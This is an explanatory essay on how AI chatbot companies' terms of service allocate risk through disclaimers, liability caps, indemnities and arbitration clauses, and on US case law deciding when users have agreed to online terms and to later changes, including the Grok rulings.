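# Can unilaterally updated terms of service meaningfully allocate risk from AI systems?

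## What do AI companies' terms say about who bears the risk?

Terms of service are the standard contract that a company publishes for the people who use its service. Anyone who wants to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has to accept one. In it, the company lists what users may not do, declines to promise that the model's answers are right, limits what it would pay if something went wrong, and keeps the power to rewrite the document later. Together these clauses allocate risk, meaning they set out who pays when a harm occurs. Negligence law, product liability and consumer protection statutes also determine who pays and sometimes override the contract, so how much risk the terms can move depends on both their wording and the surrounding law.

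Lawyers call a document of this kind a standard-form contract. One side drafts it and offers the same text to everybody; the other side can accept it or go without. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly negotiate with each of them, and uniform terms let it estimate its exposure in advance, so the form has a real justification. It also gives the drafting side every choice about wording. Scholars of online commerce have complained for years that consumers' terms go “largely unread, not understood and accepted without possibility of negotiation,” as Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) put it in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*. (Private ordering is rule-making by contract instead of by legislation.)

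### The documents

The contract usually consists of several documents. For a US subscriber to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the main one is Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on October 8, 2025 and was still in force in July 2026. It makes three other kinds of text part of the contract, namely the company's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses, its policy on supported countries, and any “supplemental terms” that Anthropic posts for a particular feature. Where supplemental terms conflict with the main text, the supplemental terms prevail.

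OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for US users of ChatGPT have much the same structure. They incorporate a separate set of product rules, the *Service Terms*, and require users to follow the company's usage policies, but they leave the privacy policy outside the contract. The product rules can affect liability. For example, they make anyone who builds a custom GPT (a tailored version of ChatGPT that other people can use) responsible for ensuring that any outside service it connects to complies with OpenAI's developer terms.

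Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules for a model that now works longer and more independently, while others add controls for when Claude takes physical actions. The resulting *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12. It contains prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain other uses, such as consumer-facing chatbots. It applies to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of products that other firms build on Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

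The terms that apply depend on who the user is and where they live. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover consumer use of the Grok chatbot, and the company has separate enterprise terms and special terms for Europe. OpenAI has a different document for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under a regional version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user contracts with an Irish company. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty for AI agents, archived the relevant texts in April 2026, and its OpenAI collection alone contained six documents and an index page.

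### The clauses

US law reads certain promises about quality into many sales even when nobody wrote them down, such as that a product is fit for ordinary use. AI companies use warranty disclaimers to withdraw those promises. OpenAI offers its services “as is” and does not warrant that they will be “uninterrupted, accurate or error free.” Anthropic expressly disclaims accuracy and reliability and puts use “solely at your own risk.” Software companies have used similar language for decades, but it has more effect in an AI contract because chatbots usually fail by giving wrong answers.

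Both companies also require users to check outputs. Claude users agree not to rely on outputs “without independently confirming their accuracy,” and ChatGPT users agree to evaluate outputs, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. If a user skipped the check, the company can argue that the user caused the loss. Anthropic also makes users responsible for “all Actions” that Claude takes on their behalf as an agent, carrying out tasks such as operating software, although it warns in the same section that actions may not “operate as you intended.” On that wording, the user bears the risk that the model misunderstands an instruction as well as the risk that the instruction was bad.

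A liability cap limits how much a company pays if it is found liable. Anthropic excludes all damages, including direct losses, and then caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the previous six months. Read literally, the exclusion already reduces its liability to zero, and the cap is a fallback in case a court rejects the exclusion. OpenAI excludes only indirect and similar losses, including lost profits, and caps the rest at the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees. In April 2026, Loyal Agents recorded Gemini's cap as $200 or twelve months' fees and Grok's as $100 or the fees paid. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their limits apply only as far as the law permits, and the law does not permit them everywhere.

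An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, typically when a third party sues. Anthropic requires one from every US consumer, covering claims and attorneys' fees arising from “your access to, use of, or alleged use of the services.” Under that wording, the user need not be at fault. The liability cap does not limit what the user owes, because it protects only Anthropic and its associates. OpenAI now asks for an indemnity only from “a business or organization,” but Edwards and colleagues found that in early 2023 its ChatGPT terms required one from users generally. The change shows that terms can move in users' favor even when nobody negotiates them.

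OpenAI also has an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Otherwise they give up jury trials and class actions, even for claims that arose before the terms existed, though they can still use small claims court. The clause changes the cost of enforcing OpenAI's legal duties but leaves the duties themselves unchanged. Few people would pursue a $100 loss alone, but a class action lets thousands of people with small losses share one set of lawyers. OpenAI's terms restore a little of that sharing by grouping similar claims. When 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar demands within 90 days of each other, the arbitration firm hears them in groups of up to 50. Anthropic has no arbitration clause in its US consumer terms and sends all disputes to the courts of San Francisco.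 SpaceXSI sends disputes to the courts of two Texas counties, or to arbitration if that choice of courts fails, and has users waive class actions.

Rules on prohibited uses also help determine who bears losses. Anthropic bars people from relying on Claude “to buy or sell securities.” OpenAI forbids using output about a person for any purpose with “a legal or material impact on that person,” and gives credit, housing, medical and legal decisions as examples. So a user who loses money on Claude's stock tip, or a landlord who turns away a tenant because of ChatGPT's output, has broken the contract. The company may close the account, in Anthropic's case without a refund, and Anthropic's indemnity also covers the breach. Claude users also agree that Anthropic can obtain an injunction against certain breaches without proving damage. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield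 for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Oliver Roberts, who co-leads the AI practice at the law firm Holtzman Vogel, called OpenAI's wording on professional advice “just a shift in liability” and added that nobody yet knows whether it will suffice.

Companies can change their terms unilaterally, which makes every other term provisional. Anthropic may revise its terms "at our discretion" and treats anyone who keeps using Claude after the new text appears as having agreed to it. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users; all other changes take effect on posting. SpaceXSI reserves "the right to modify these Terms," and its Grok consumer terms went through at least seven versions between January 2025 and October 2026, counting the copies that Loyal Agents collected and the two latest editions. Whether a user who never opened the later versions has agreed to them is a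 separate legal question.

### How alike the terms are

The most systematic reading of these contracts is *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026), which examines six services from the position of an EU consumer: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral. Its codebook has 59 questions about the service, user inputs, outputs, and the applicable law. Four annotators worked in pairs, with two people coding each service, and used 21 documents archived on November 6, 2025.

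The paired readers disagreed 86 times, on roughly a quarter of all the answers, which is a striking rate for researchers who had rehearsed the task. In about two thirds of those cases, one reader had recorded something the other had not. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms discussed each disagreement with the pair and settled it. The readers disagreed twice over Le Chat, the only service with all its terms in a single document, and 24 times over Copilot.

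The six providers' terms hardly differ on liability. All make users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable for both, particularly where a third party complains. None accepts liability for outputs, promises any level of accuracy or performance, or even clearly describes what the service does. All six may also change the service without notice, although they give 30 days' notice of changes to the *terms*. (Anthropic's US text contains no such period, so the promise probably belongs to its European version.) A company can therefore replace the model behind a subscription overnight without changing the contract, and the subscriber has no contractual standard of quality to judge the new model against.

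Pandit and colleagues object most to the clauses on outputs. The user controls only their own prompt, but an output also depends on the training data, the model and the system prompt, which is instructions the provider adds. They accept that responsibility for inputs can be fair, because the user alone chooses them. A familiar principle in the economics of law places a risk on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, and for a plain factual error that is more often the provider. The objection is weaker when the harm comes from deliberate misuse, because someone who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into writing a convincing scam has a good deal of control over the result. The providers' terms make the user responsible for both the scam and the factual error.

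AI providers were already assigning risk to users within months of ChatGPT's release. Between January and March 2023, a pilot study by Edwards and colleagues compared the terms of 13 providers of text, image, audio and video generators, focusing on copyright and privacy. The providers gave up ownership of outputs and accepted no risk from them. The researchers describe that risk as assigned “firmly and unconditionally to the user.” They also write that every provider placed liability for copyright infringement on the user, but their table records no answer for Google's Bard, CLOVA Studio and DeepL, which leaves ten of 13. Midjourney, an image generator, was the bluntest, writing that if a user knowingly infringed someone's rights and that cost the company money, “we're going to come find you and collect that money from you.”

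The terms barely differed by type of model, country or size of company. Edwards and colleagues suspect that smaller firms copied their wording from social media sites. They also see the terms as reflecting a strategy they call the platformisation paradigm, in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like hosting sites. US and EU law shields those sites from some liability because they store other people's content. The analogy is weak, since a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model and the user supplies only the question.

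Only OpenAI and Google appear in both studies, and the researchers asked different questions, so the two studies together cannot measure a trend. Both found the same basic position on outputs, though, and the market grew enormously between them. Edwards and colleagues had wondered whether competition would produce fairer terms or whether a de facto cartel would keep imposing the clauses that suited providers best. Competition had not changed the terms on outputs by November 2025. This does not prove coordination, because companies that fear the same open-ended lawsuits will write similar clauses without consulting each other, and their terms do differ on indemnities, arbitration and notice. Loyal Agents compared Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found the same allocation of risk in the free and paid consumer versions.

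### What a liability cap leaves

The size of the cap depends on how much the user has paid. Suppose a Claude subscriber asks whether her lease lets her leave early without a penalty. Claude wrongly answers yes, she moves out, and she owes the landlord $8,000. Even if a court found Anthropic liable and rejected its exclusion of damages, the cap, if upheld, would limit her recovery to the larger of $100 and the fees she paid in the six months before the loss. She would bear any remaining loss.

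AI CERTs puts the price of Claude Pro at roughly $20 a month, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Sued for Fraud*, an article on a lawsuit over usage limits, puts the two Max plans at $100 and $200. After six months on each plan, the formula yields these results:

| Plan | Fees in six months | Cap | Loss she bears | Share of the $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $100 | $7,900 | 98.75% |
| Pro, $20 a month | $120 | $120 | $7,880 | 98.5% |
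| Max, $100 a month | $600 | $600 | $7,400 | 92.5% |
| Max, $200 a month | $1,200 | $1,200 | $6,800 | 85% |

If she had joined Pro only two months earlier, her fees would come to $40 and the $100 minimum would apply. OpenAI's formula counts twelve months of fees instead of six, so a year of payments at $20 a month would raise the cap to $240, or 3% of her loss. The $120 cap also covers all her claims together, so a second costly mistake would draw on the same amount. If the exclusion of damages were also enforceable, she would recover nothing. Even if it weren't, she would have to go to court in San Francisco to collect her $120.

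The cap is based on the subscription price, regardless of the size of the harm. One defense is that a $20 subscription cannot fund insurance against mistakes in every lease, tax return and business plan that users bring to a chatbot, and that the user knows what is at stake in a given conversation while the company does not. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the contract, where it states that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits. But the user cannot know how often the model gets leases wrong. The provider is better placed to find out, and it could spread the cost of errors over millions of subscribers by charging slightly more.

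### Four losses

Terms of service allocate risk through the person who accepted them, so their effect depends largely on who is harmed. The subscriber with the lease is the easiest case for the company because she is an adult, paying user who agreed to the terms and lost money. Every clause applies to her on its face, and the remaining question is how many of them a court would enforce.

When a child is harmed, the person who accepted the terms may be a minor, and the people who sue may be parents who never had an account. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, while OpenAI accepts them from 13 with the permission of a parent or guardian. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that products from Character.AI, a chatbot company, contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others toward violence against their families.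 A $100 liability cap has no sensible relation to an injury or a death.

Sometimes the victim has never used the service. Pandit and colleagues cite the use of Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, after which X, the social network that offers the chatbot, repeated that only users are responsible for outputs. A victim who never used the service has not agreed to its liability cap or arbitration clause. If the victim sues, a provider whose terms include an indemnity can seek reimbursement from the user, but this helps only if the provider can identify the user and the user can pay.

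The last case involves a deployer, a business that puts a provider's model into its own product or operations. A customer acts on an answer that the business's chatbot invented, loses money and sues the business. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for such answers. The deployer has one contract with its customer and another with the provider, and their terms can differ. If courts refuse to enforce the deployer's disclaimer against a consumer but uphold the provider's liability cap against the deployer, the deployer owes the customer the full loss and can recover only up to the cap from the provider.

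## When does a user agree to terms shown online?

To enforce a liability cap or any other clause in its terms, a company must first show that the user agreed to them. US courts decide this under state contract law and apply the same principles to websites as to paper forms. Users don't sign anything, so the main evidence is usually a screenshot of the page where they registered or paid. Much of the recent law comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

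People who admit that they saw the terms and went ahead can rarely argue that they didn't agree. For everyone else, the test is set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). The company must prove that its website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and that the user then did something, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously showed assent.

To decide whether a user had notice of the terms, judges ask whether a reasonably prudent internet user would have seen the text. They consider its size, color and position, and the context of the transaction. Someone who opens an account for a continuing service should expect terms, while someone making a single purchase has less reason to look for them. For the user to assent, the page must make clear which act counts as agreement. A line such as “By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms” is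 enough.

Neither requirement depends on whether the user read the terms. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), people can agree through conduct if they intend the act and have reason to know that the other side may take it as agreement. A company can observe a click but not what the visitor read beforehand. If failing to read were a defense, anyone could walk away from a contract that turned out badly, and the terms would bind only people who read them. The rule applies even though consumer terms go largely unread. The notice requirement makes this rule easier to defend, because a user who had a fair chance to read the terms and did not has knowingly taken a risk.

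### From browsewrap to clickwrap

Courts sort online terms by how the user supposedly accepts them. Browsewrap terms are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, without any act of agreement, and courts consistently refuse to enforce them. Clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or click a button that says "I agree," and courts routinely enforce it. They usually enforce scrollwrap too, which requires the user to scroll through the full text before agreeing. The hard cases mostly involve sign-in wrap, a notice near a sign-up or login button saying that anyone who proceeds accepts the linked terms.

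The early cases concerned pages that barely mentioned their terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), visitors clicked a button to download a free program, and the only reference to license terms was further down the page, where they had to scroll to see it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the license did not bind them. The terms were easier to find in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which a customer sued after the retailer canceled his order for discounted tablets. The retailer relied on a "Terms of Use" link that appeared on every page and close to the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the retailer because nothing on the site told shoppers that buying meant agreeing to the terms.

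In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the Second Circuit held that Uber's registration screen gave users reasonable notice of its terms and that registering showed assent. The screen fitted on a phone without scrolling, and text under the buttons told users that by creating an account they agreed to the terms. The text was dark on a white background, with blue underlined links.

*Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022) involved websites that offered free rewards and collected phone numbers. The notice was in tiny gray type near a large green button, and its links were underlined but the same gray as the text around them. The Ninth Circuit found the notice inconspicuous. It also found that users had not assented, because the text read “I understand and agree” without saying that clicking the button counted as agreement. That second ground has mattered more since, because it allows a court to refuse enforcement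 over one missing phrase.

### Two strict decisions in 2025

In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla paid $39 for a trial month of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The subscription would renew at $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed the charges about a year later. She sued on behalf of similar California customers, and ClassPass asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

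ClassPass relied on three successive screens, each with a notice in small gray type and the words “Terms of Use” in blue. The first screen asked for an email address and placed the notice below both the “Continue” button and a separate button for signing up through Facebook, so a person who had typed in an address had little reason to read that far. On the next screen the notice began “By signing up you agree,” but the button read “Continue,” so users had to infer that continuing meant signing up. The checkout page had “I agree to the Terms of Use” above a button marked “Redeem now,” with nothing to connect the two. That notice came just after a line about gift cards, and the majority thought a hurried shopper might assume it concerned gift cards.

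The context did not help ClassPass. The company invited people to join and called the purchase a membership, which suggests a lasting relationship, but it also promised “no commitments” and did not ask Chabolla to create an account. ClassPass argued that the judges should consider the screens together. The majority replied, “Three faulty notices do not equal a proper one,” as quoted in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, a Technology & Marketing Law Blog post by Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law.

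Judge Jay Bybee dissented. Chabolla had clicked three times beside a notice of the terms and had entered her card details, and Bybee thought any reasonable user in the 2020s would have understood that this meant agreeing to them. He also warned that “minor differences between websites will yield opposite results” and that companies would have to guess which details a court might hold against them. He predicted that they would switch to clickwrap, which might be good policy but was for legislators to adopt. Melcher, Culp and Grandin report in *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* that the panel voted two to one in May 2025 to deny ClassPass's request for reconsideration.

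*Godun* came seven weeks after *Chabolla*. JustAnswer connects people with experts, and its users paid between $1 and $5 to ask a question. Under its terms, that payment enrolled them in a subscription at $46 to $60 a month. The company had redesigned its payment page several times, so the judges assessed several versions. One plaintiff had seen gray text on a gray background, away from the button. Another had seen text in a legible color, but it was still small and not directly above or below the button. The judges found neither notice conspicuous enough.

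The other three plaintiffs saw a notice that began “I agree,” with a box the site had already ticked, and a button marked “Connect now.” The court did not need to decide whether they would have noticed it, because nothing told them which act would count as agreement. It added in a footnote that the result might have been different if users had needed to tick the box themselves, because the agreement would then have been a clickwrap. JustAnswer may therefore have lost that part of the case because it ticked the box in advance.

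Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion and also a concurrence arguing that the precedent behind it was wrong. In ordinary contract law, courts give words and acts their reasonable meaning, and nobody has to announce that an act will count as acceptance. Nelson wrote that the Ninth Circuit came very close to demanding "magic words." He preferred the approach of the Second Circuit, which accepted an "I agree" notice without a "by clicking" clause in *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023). Under these two approaches, the same screen could bind a customer who sues in New York but not one who sues in San Francisco. Nelson's historical argument is strong, though he conceded that the stricter rule is at least clear. That rule also puts little burden on companies, which can satisfy it by adding a few words.

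### Similar screens, different results

In *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC* (April 2026), a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California reached the opposite conclusion about ClassPass's screens and sent the case to arbitration. Lindsey Blackburn had sued over credits that expired before she could use them. She had signed up through Facebook in 2019, accepted a free trial a few days later, and reactivated her membership in 2023.

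In 2019 the notice was just below the “Continue with Facebook” button, with its links in bold, underlined blue. Judge William Orrick accepted that this position made the notice somewhat less prominent but thought the links made up for it. The links on the two checkout screens were light gray, but Orrick found their bold type sufficient. Blackburn also objected that the 2023 notice referred to “the button” when there were two, and Orrick answered that she could click only one.

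The order distinguished *Chabolla* on two grounds. Blackburn had created an account, which implied a continuing relationship, and the 2019 page had the heading "Sign Up," so the reference to signing up made sense. These differences are real but small. Orrick called assent "something of a nonissue" once notice was established, whereas *Godun* treats it as a separate requirement that context cannot supply. In the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, Goldman points out that the order never cites *Godun*. Goldman also complains that it makes claims about what consumers would notice without evidence of what they do notice. That is a fair criticism of nearly every case on the subject, including those that consumers won.

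The Ninth Circuit has not settled into a single pattern either. It upheld a sign-in wrap in *Morrison v. Yippee Entertainment*, one of three decisions from August 2025 covered in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025). A year later, the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026) rejected a purchase page and two web forms from a home security company. That decision is not binding precedent, but it applied *Godun* in full. The wording in these cases shows how little can separate a contract from no contract:

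| Screen | How the notice began | Button | Contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chabolla*, name page | “By signing up you agree” | Continue | No |
| *Chabolla*, checkout | “I agree” | Redeem now | No |
| *Godun*, later payment pages | “I agree” | Connect now | No |
| *Morrison*, subscription page | “By clicking below, you agree” | Start subscription | Yes |
| *Blackburn*, 2019 sign-up | “If you sign up through Facebook, you agree” | Continue with Facebook | Yes |
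| *SimpliSafe*, first two web forms | “By submitting this number” | Next | No |

Only *Blackburn* is hard to reconcile with the rest, and it comes from a trial court. In the appeals decisions, companies that said precisely which action counted as agreement did better than those that left users to infer it. Bybee's warning applies more strongly to the visual part of the test, because no wording would let a designer know in advance how gray a notice can be before it fails.

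### Grok's two screens

Grok was the first AI chatbot to fail this test, in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided on August 13, 2026. Austin Skaggs alleged that xAI, whose terms now carry the name SpaceXSI, had disclosed users' private information to third parties. He sued in California on behalf of every US resident who had typed queries into Grok's website. A week later, xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, because both its 2025 and its 2026 terms required users to sue there. Skaggs argued that he had never received notice of these clauses, not that they were unfair.

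The company said he had agreed when he created an account in September 2025 and again whenever he sent Grok a message. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes both screens. The sign-up page had a black background and the heading “Create your account” in large white letters. Four buttons offered registration through X, email, Apple or Google. Under the buttons were a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the very bottom a gray sentence that read “By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy.” The names of the two documents were white and underlined.

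Judge Beth Labson Freeman first classified the screens. Both sides accepted that the sign-up page was a sign-in wrap. Skaggs called the chat page a browsewrap, but its notice read “By messaging Grok, you agree,” so only visitors who sent a message would have agreed. The judge treated it as a sign-in wrap too, which gave xAI a chance to enforce the terms.

The context also favored xAI. Grok did not require an account, but Skaggs had created one and had repeatedly used the service for questions about his health, finances and business. A reasonable person in that position would expect some terms to apply. This finding is useful to AI companies generally, since their regular customers use chatbots in much the same way. It was not enough for xAI, because a company must still display its terms even when users expect them to exist.

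The sign-up notice failed largely because of its position. The company described it as directly beneath every sign-up button, but a user who has chosen one button has no reason to study the others. Even someone who chose Google, the lowest of the four, would next have met the line for existing account holders. As Goldman explains in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, the judge's reasoning implies that people stop reading when they reach text that plainly does not concern them. The links were also hard to notice because they were white against light gray text, and the unclickable heading was white too. The only bright element on the page was Google's logo, near the center, which probably drew the eye away from the notice.

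On the chat page, the query box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was at the bottom. The company told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box, which the judge called “patently untrue.” A user's obvious next step was to type a question, and nothing gave them a reason to look further down. The links were not underlined, so only the slight difference between white and gray set them apart.

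Without conspicuous notice, Skaggs could not have unambiguously agreed to the terms, so the judge refused to transfer the case. The company had cited five earlier rulings that enforced forum clauses in its own terms or those of affiliated companies, but she found that each differed from this case. In two, the plaintiffs had conceded that they saw the terms, and in another, the links were blue and sat between the buttons.

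The immediate effect was that a privacy suit brought for a potentially huge class stayed in San Jose, under the Ninth Circuit's strict precedents, instead of moving to Texas. The ruling did not decide whether xAI had mishandled anyone's data. But its reasoning applies beyond the forum clause, because a user who never accepted the terms has not accepted their liability cap or class action waiver either.

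In October 2026 xAI failed to enforce an arbitration clause presented on the same sign-up page. Devin Rose had paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version, and alleged that xAI then charged him $30 in each of the next three months without properly disclosing that the subscription would renew. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise adopted the reasoning in *Skaggs* on the visual design and kept the proposed class action in court. The extra charges came to only $90, so keeping a class action possible may matter more to Rose than any later argument about disclosure. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, notes that the notice referred to “continuing” while the buttons read “Sign up with,” another possible flaw, which the order did not address.

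Goldman had expected xAI to appeal *Skaggs*, but no appeal had come to light by early November 2026. A refusal to transfer a case normally cannot be appealed immediately, but federal arbitration law allows an immediate appeal from a refusal to compel arbitration, so *Rose* offered the quicker route to the Ninth Circuit. The two rulings come from trial judges and do not bind other courts. They also have little bearing on ChatGPT or Claude, whose sign-up pages a court would have to examine separately. That same October, a federal judge in New York sent a suit against the social network X to Texas under X's terms. X's sign-up page had a blue underlined link near the "Create My Account" button, and the plaintiff had no lawyer.

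### What a tick box would settle

A company could easily correct these design mistakes by adding an empty box marked “I agree to the Terms of Service” and refusing to create an account until the user ticks it. In the August 2025 *Massel* case, the Ninth Circuit enforced a dating site's terms because users had to tick an “Agree” box to get in, even though the links to the terms were neither blue nor capitalized. Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises online businesses, observed that a required checkbox would have spared xAI the inquiry into type and color.

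Companies hesitate to adopt clickwrap because each extra step may put some customers off. In *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the move to add cost and friction. For a chatbot that people return to daily, one tick at registration is a small burden. The reply is therefore largely right, and *Skaggs* is better read as a warning about careless design than as a lasting obstacle to AI companies' terms.

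A new screen can fix the problem only for people who see it. Anyone who joined Grok through the old page would have to accept the terms again, and whether continued use could count as acceptance is a separate question about later changes to terms. SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms still treat accessing and using the service as agreement, and their fallback to arbitration depends on the same assent.

Companies also need records of which screens each user saw. In a suit over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the plaintiffs claimed that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had never specified which plaintiff saw which, KQED reported. The judge declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, though perhaps not because of the missing screenshots. ClassPass, by contrast, could show the judge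 in *Blackburn* the screens from 2019 and 2023.

Even with good records, a tick proves only that a user saw a request to agree and responded to it, not that the user opened the link, understood the liability cap or could have negotiated it. A tick also does not make every clause enforceable. In August 2026, another federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that tenants had accepted by ticking a box, because the company could rewrite it at will.

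A valid click can nevertheless bind a user to rules that the terms only incorporate by reference. In *SimpliSafe*, both sides agreed that one of the two plaintiffs had accepted the company's terms through a third web form, which only he had seen. Those terms incorporated the rules of the American Arbitration Association, which took several more steps to reach. The Ninth Circuit held that incorporating those rules was clear enough to let an arbitrator decide which of his disputes belonged in arbitration, and it sent all of his claims there.

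## Can a company change the terms after the user has joined?

A user who ticks a box accepts the terms as they stand that day. Most AI companies' terms also let the company change them unilaterally, and people may keep the same chatbot account for years. By the time something goes wrong, the company may be relying on a version that the user never opened.

Under US law, a company generally has to notify users of the new terms and get their assent, much as it did when they joined. Courts in some states also examine the clause that lets the company change the terms. If the company can rewrite everything at will, its promise may be illusory, meaning that it never committed the company to anything, and the user's promise in return can also be unenforceable.

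### Notice of a change

Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America took over the business and posted a revised contract on its website, with new service charges, an arbitration clause, a class action waiver and a clause choosing New York law. Douglas said nobody told him. He kept making calls for four years, then learned of the charges and sued. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled that he had not accepted the new contract.

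In Douglas v. Talk America, the court treated a revised contract as an offer, which has no effect until the other side accepts it. The court said customers need not keep checking a website for changes. Without notice, Douglas would have had to visit the site every day and compare the posted contract with his own, word by word. The court added that continued use might count as assent, but only after proper notice.

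Some courts have been more lenient. Vernita Miracle-Pond accepted the terms of Shutterfly, a photo service, in 2014, and Shutterfly added an arbitration clause the next year. She later sued, alleging that the company had extracted biometric identifiers from users' photos. The Northern District of Illinois observed that Shutterfly's revision clause required no notice beyond posting the new text. The court still sent her claim to arbitration, according to Carlton Fields' *Illinois Federal Court Finds Shutterfly User Must Arbitrate Illinois Biometric Privacy Claim*, because she had agreed to the revision clause at the start and had kept using the service.

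### Tile's email

Many companies now announce changes to their terms by email, and the Ninth Circuit's *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026) shows how little may be required of such an email for the new terms to bind users. The plaintiffs alleged that stalkers had followed them using Tile's small tracking devices, and they blamed how Tile and its parent company, Life360, had designed and marketed the product. One plaintiff, Melissa Broad, had accepted Tile's January 2021 terms, and another, suing as Jane Doe, had accepted the February 2023 terms.

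The older terms had an arbitration clause, but a separate clause gave courts in Northern California exclusive authority over disputes. The trial judge therefore concluded that a court should decide whether the arbitration clause was enforceable, and she found it partly unconscionable. Tile's new terms, issued in October 2023, removed the conflict between the clauses and left questions of enforceability to the arbitrator, so the judge could not decide them if those terms applied.

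Tile emailed every account holder at their registered address. The email had a plain heading about updated terms and a bold blue link, and in it Tile told users that anyone who used the app on or after November 26, 2023 would be agreeing to the new version. Broad found the email in her spam folder when she looked for it in January 2024, and Doe never knew Tile had sent it. Both opened the app in 2024.

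The trial judge held that neither had accepted the new terms, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. On the question of notice, the appeals judges thought that people who register an email address for a continuing service should expect updates there, and that Tile's email was clear. They counted it against Tile that the company gave no other notice, although it could have shown users a box to tick when they next opened the app. They decided that the points in Tile's favor outweighed this one, but left open that a mass email might not be enough in another case.

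The court treated opening the app as sufficient for assent. Doe had downloaded it in March 2024 to use a feature called Scan and Secure, which she hoped would locate her alleged stalker's tracker. Under the court's reasoning, she agreed to arbitrate her claims about the tracker by using the app to search for it. Her purpose made no difference because the test is based only on outward conduct.

The appeals judges treated an email to a registered address as notice wherever it landed, including in Broad's spam folder. They did not consider that she had found the email there, because Tile had failed to argue in the trial court that she agreed by viewing it. *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that some addresses are dead and some servers block messages, and that the court did not consider users whom the email never reached. Goldman also doubts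 that notice ever depended on counting factors for and against it.

The weakest part of the decision is a footnote. In the arbitration section of its earlier terms, Tile had promised that it "will not enforce material changes to this section unless you expressly agree to them." The judges answered that the email had specified which act would count as agreement, so users who then opened the app had expressly agreed. But opening an app is conduct, and California's Civil Code defines a contract as express when the parties state its terms in words and implied when they show them by conduct. If a company can turn conduct into express agreement by announcing that it counts, the promise gave Tile's users no more protection than the ordinary rule already did.

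The decision is not binding precedent, but its facts are close to those of a chatbot account, where users register an email address and come back often. AI companies will probably cite it.

### Silence and abandoned accounts

Five months later, different Ninth Circuit judges refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that a company had also sent by email. In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026), Scott Rickes, a former manager, sued the company for age discrimination. Thermo Fisher had sent four emails about the agreement to his work address in 2019, and it treated employees who did not opt out within 45 days as having accepted. Its records did not show that Rickes had opened any of the emails or clicked the link. He said that he received a great deal of work email and had never seen the agreement. The judges held that silence alone is not assent, and that staying in the job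 did not change this.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since Doe had not read her email either. One difference is that Doe downloaded and used an app after the date Tile had given, whereas Rickes merely carried on working. In *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) add that courts are often stricter about arbitration agreements with employees than with consumers. That is reasonable, because an employee who rejects the new terms may have to give up a salary. As lawyers for retailers, they still advise clients to keep proof that customers interacted with the terms.

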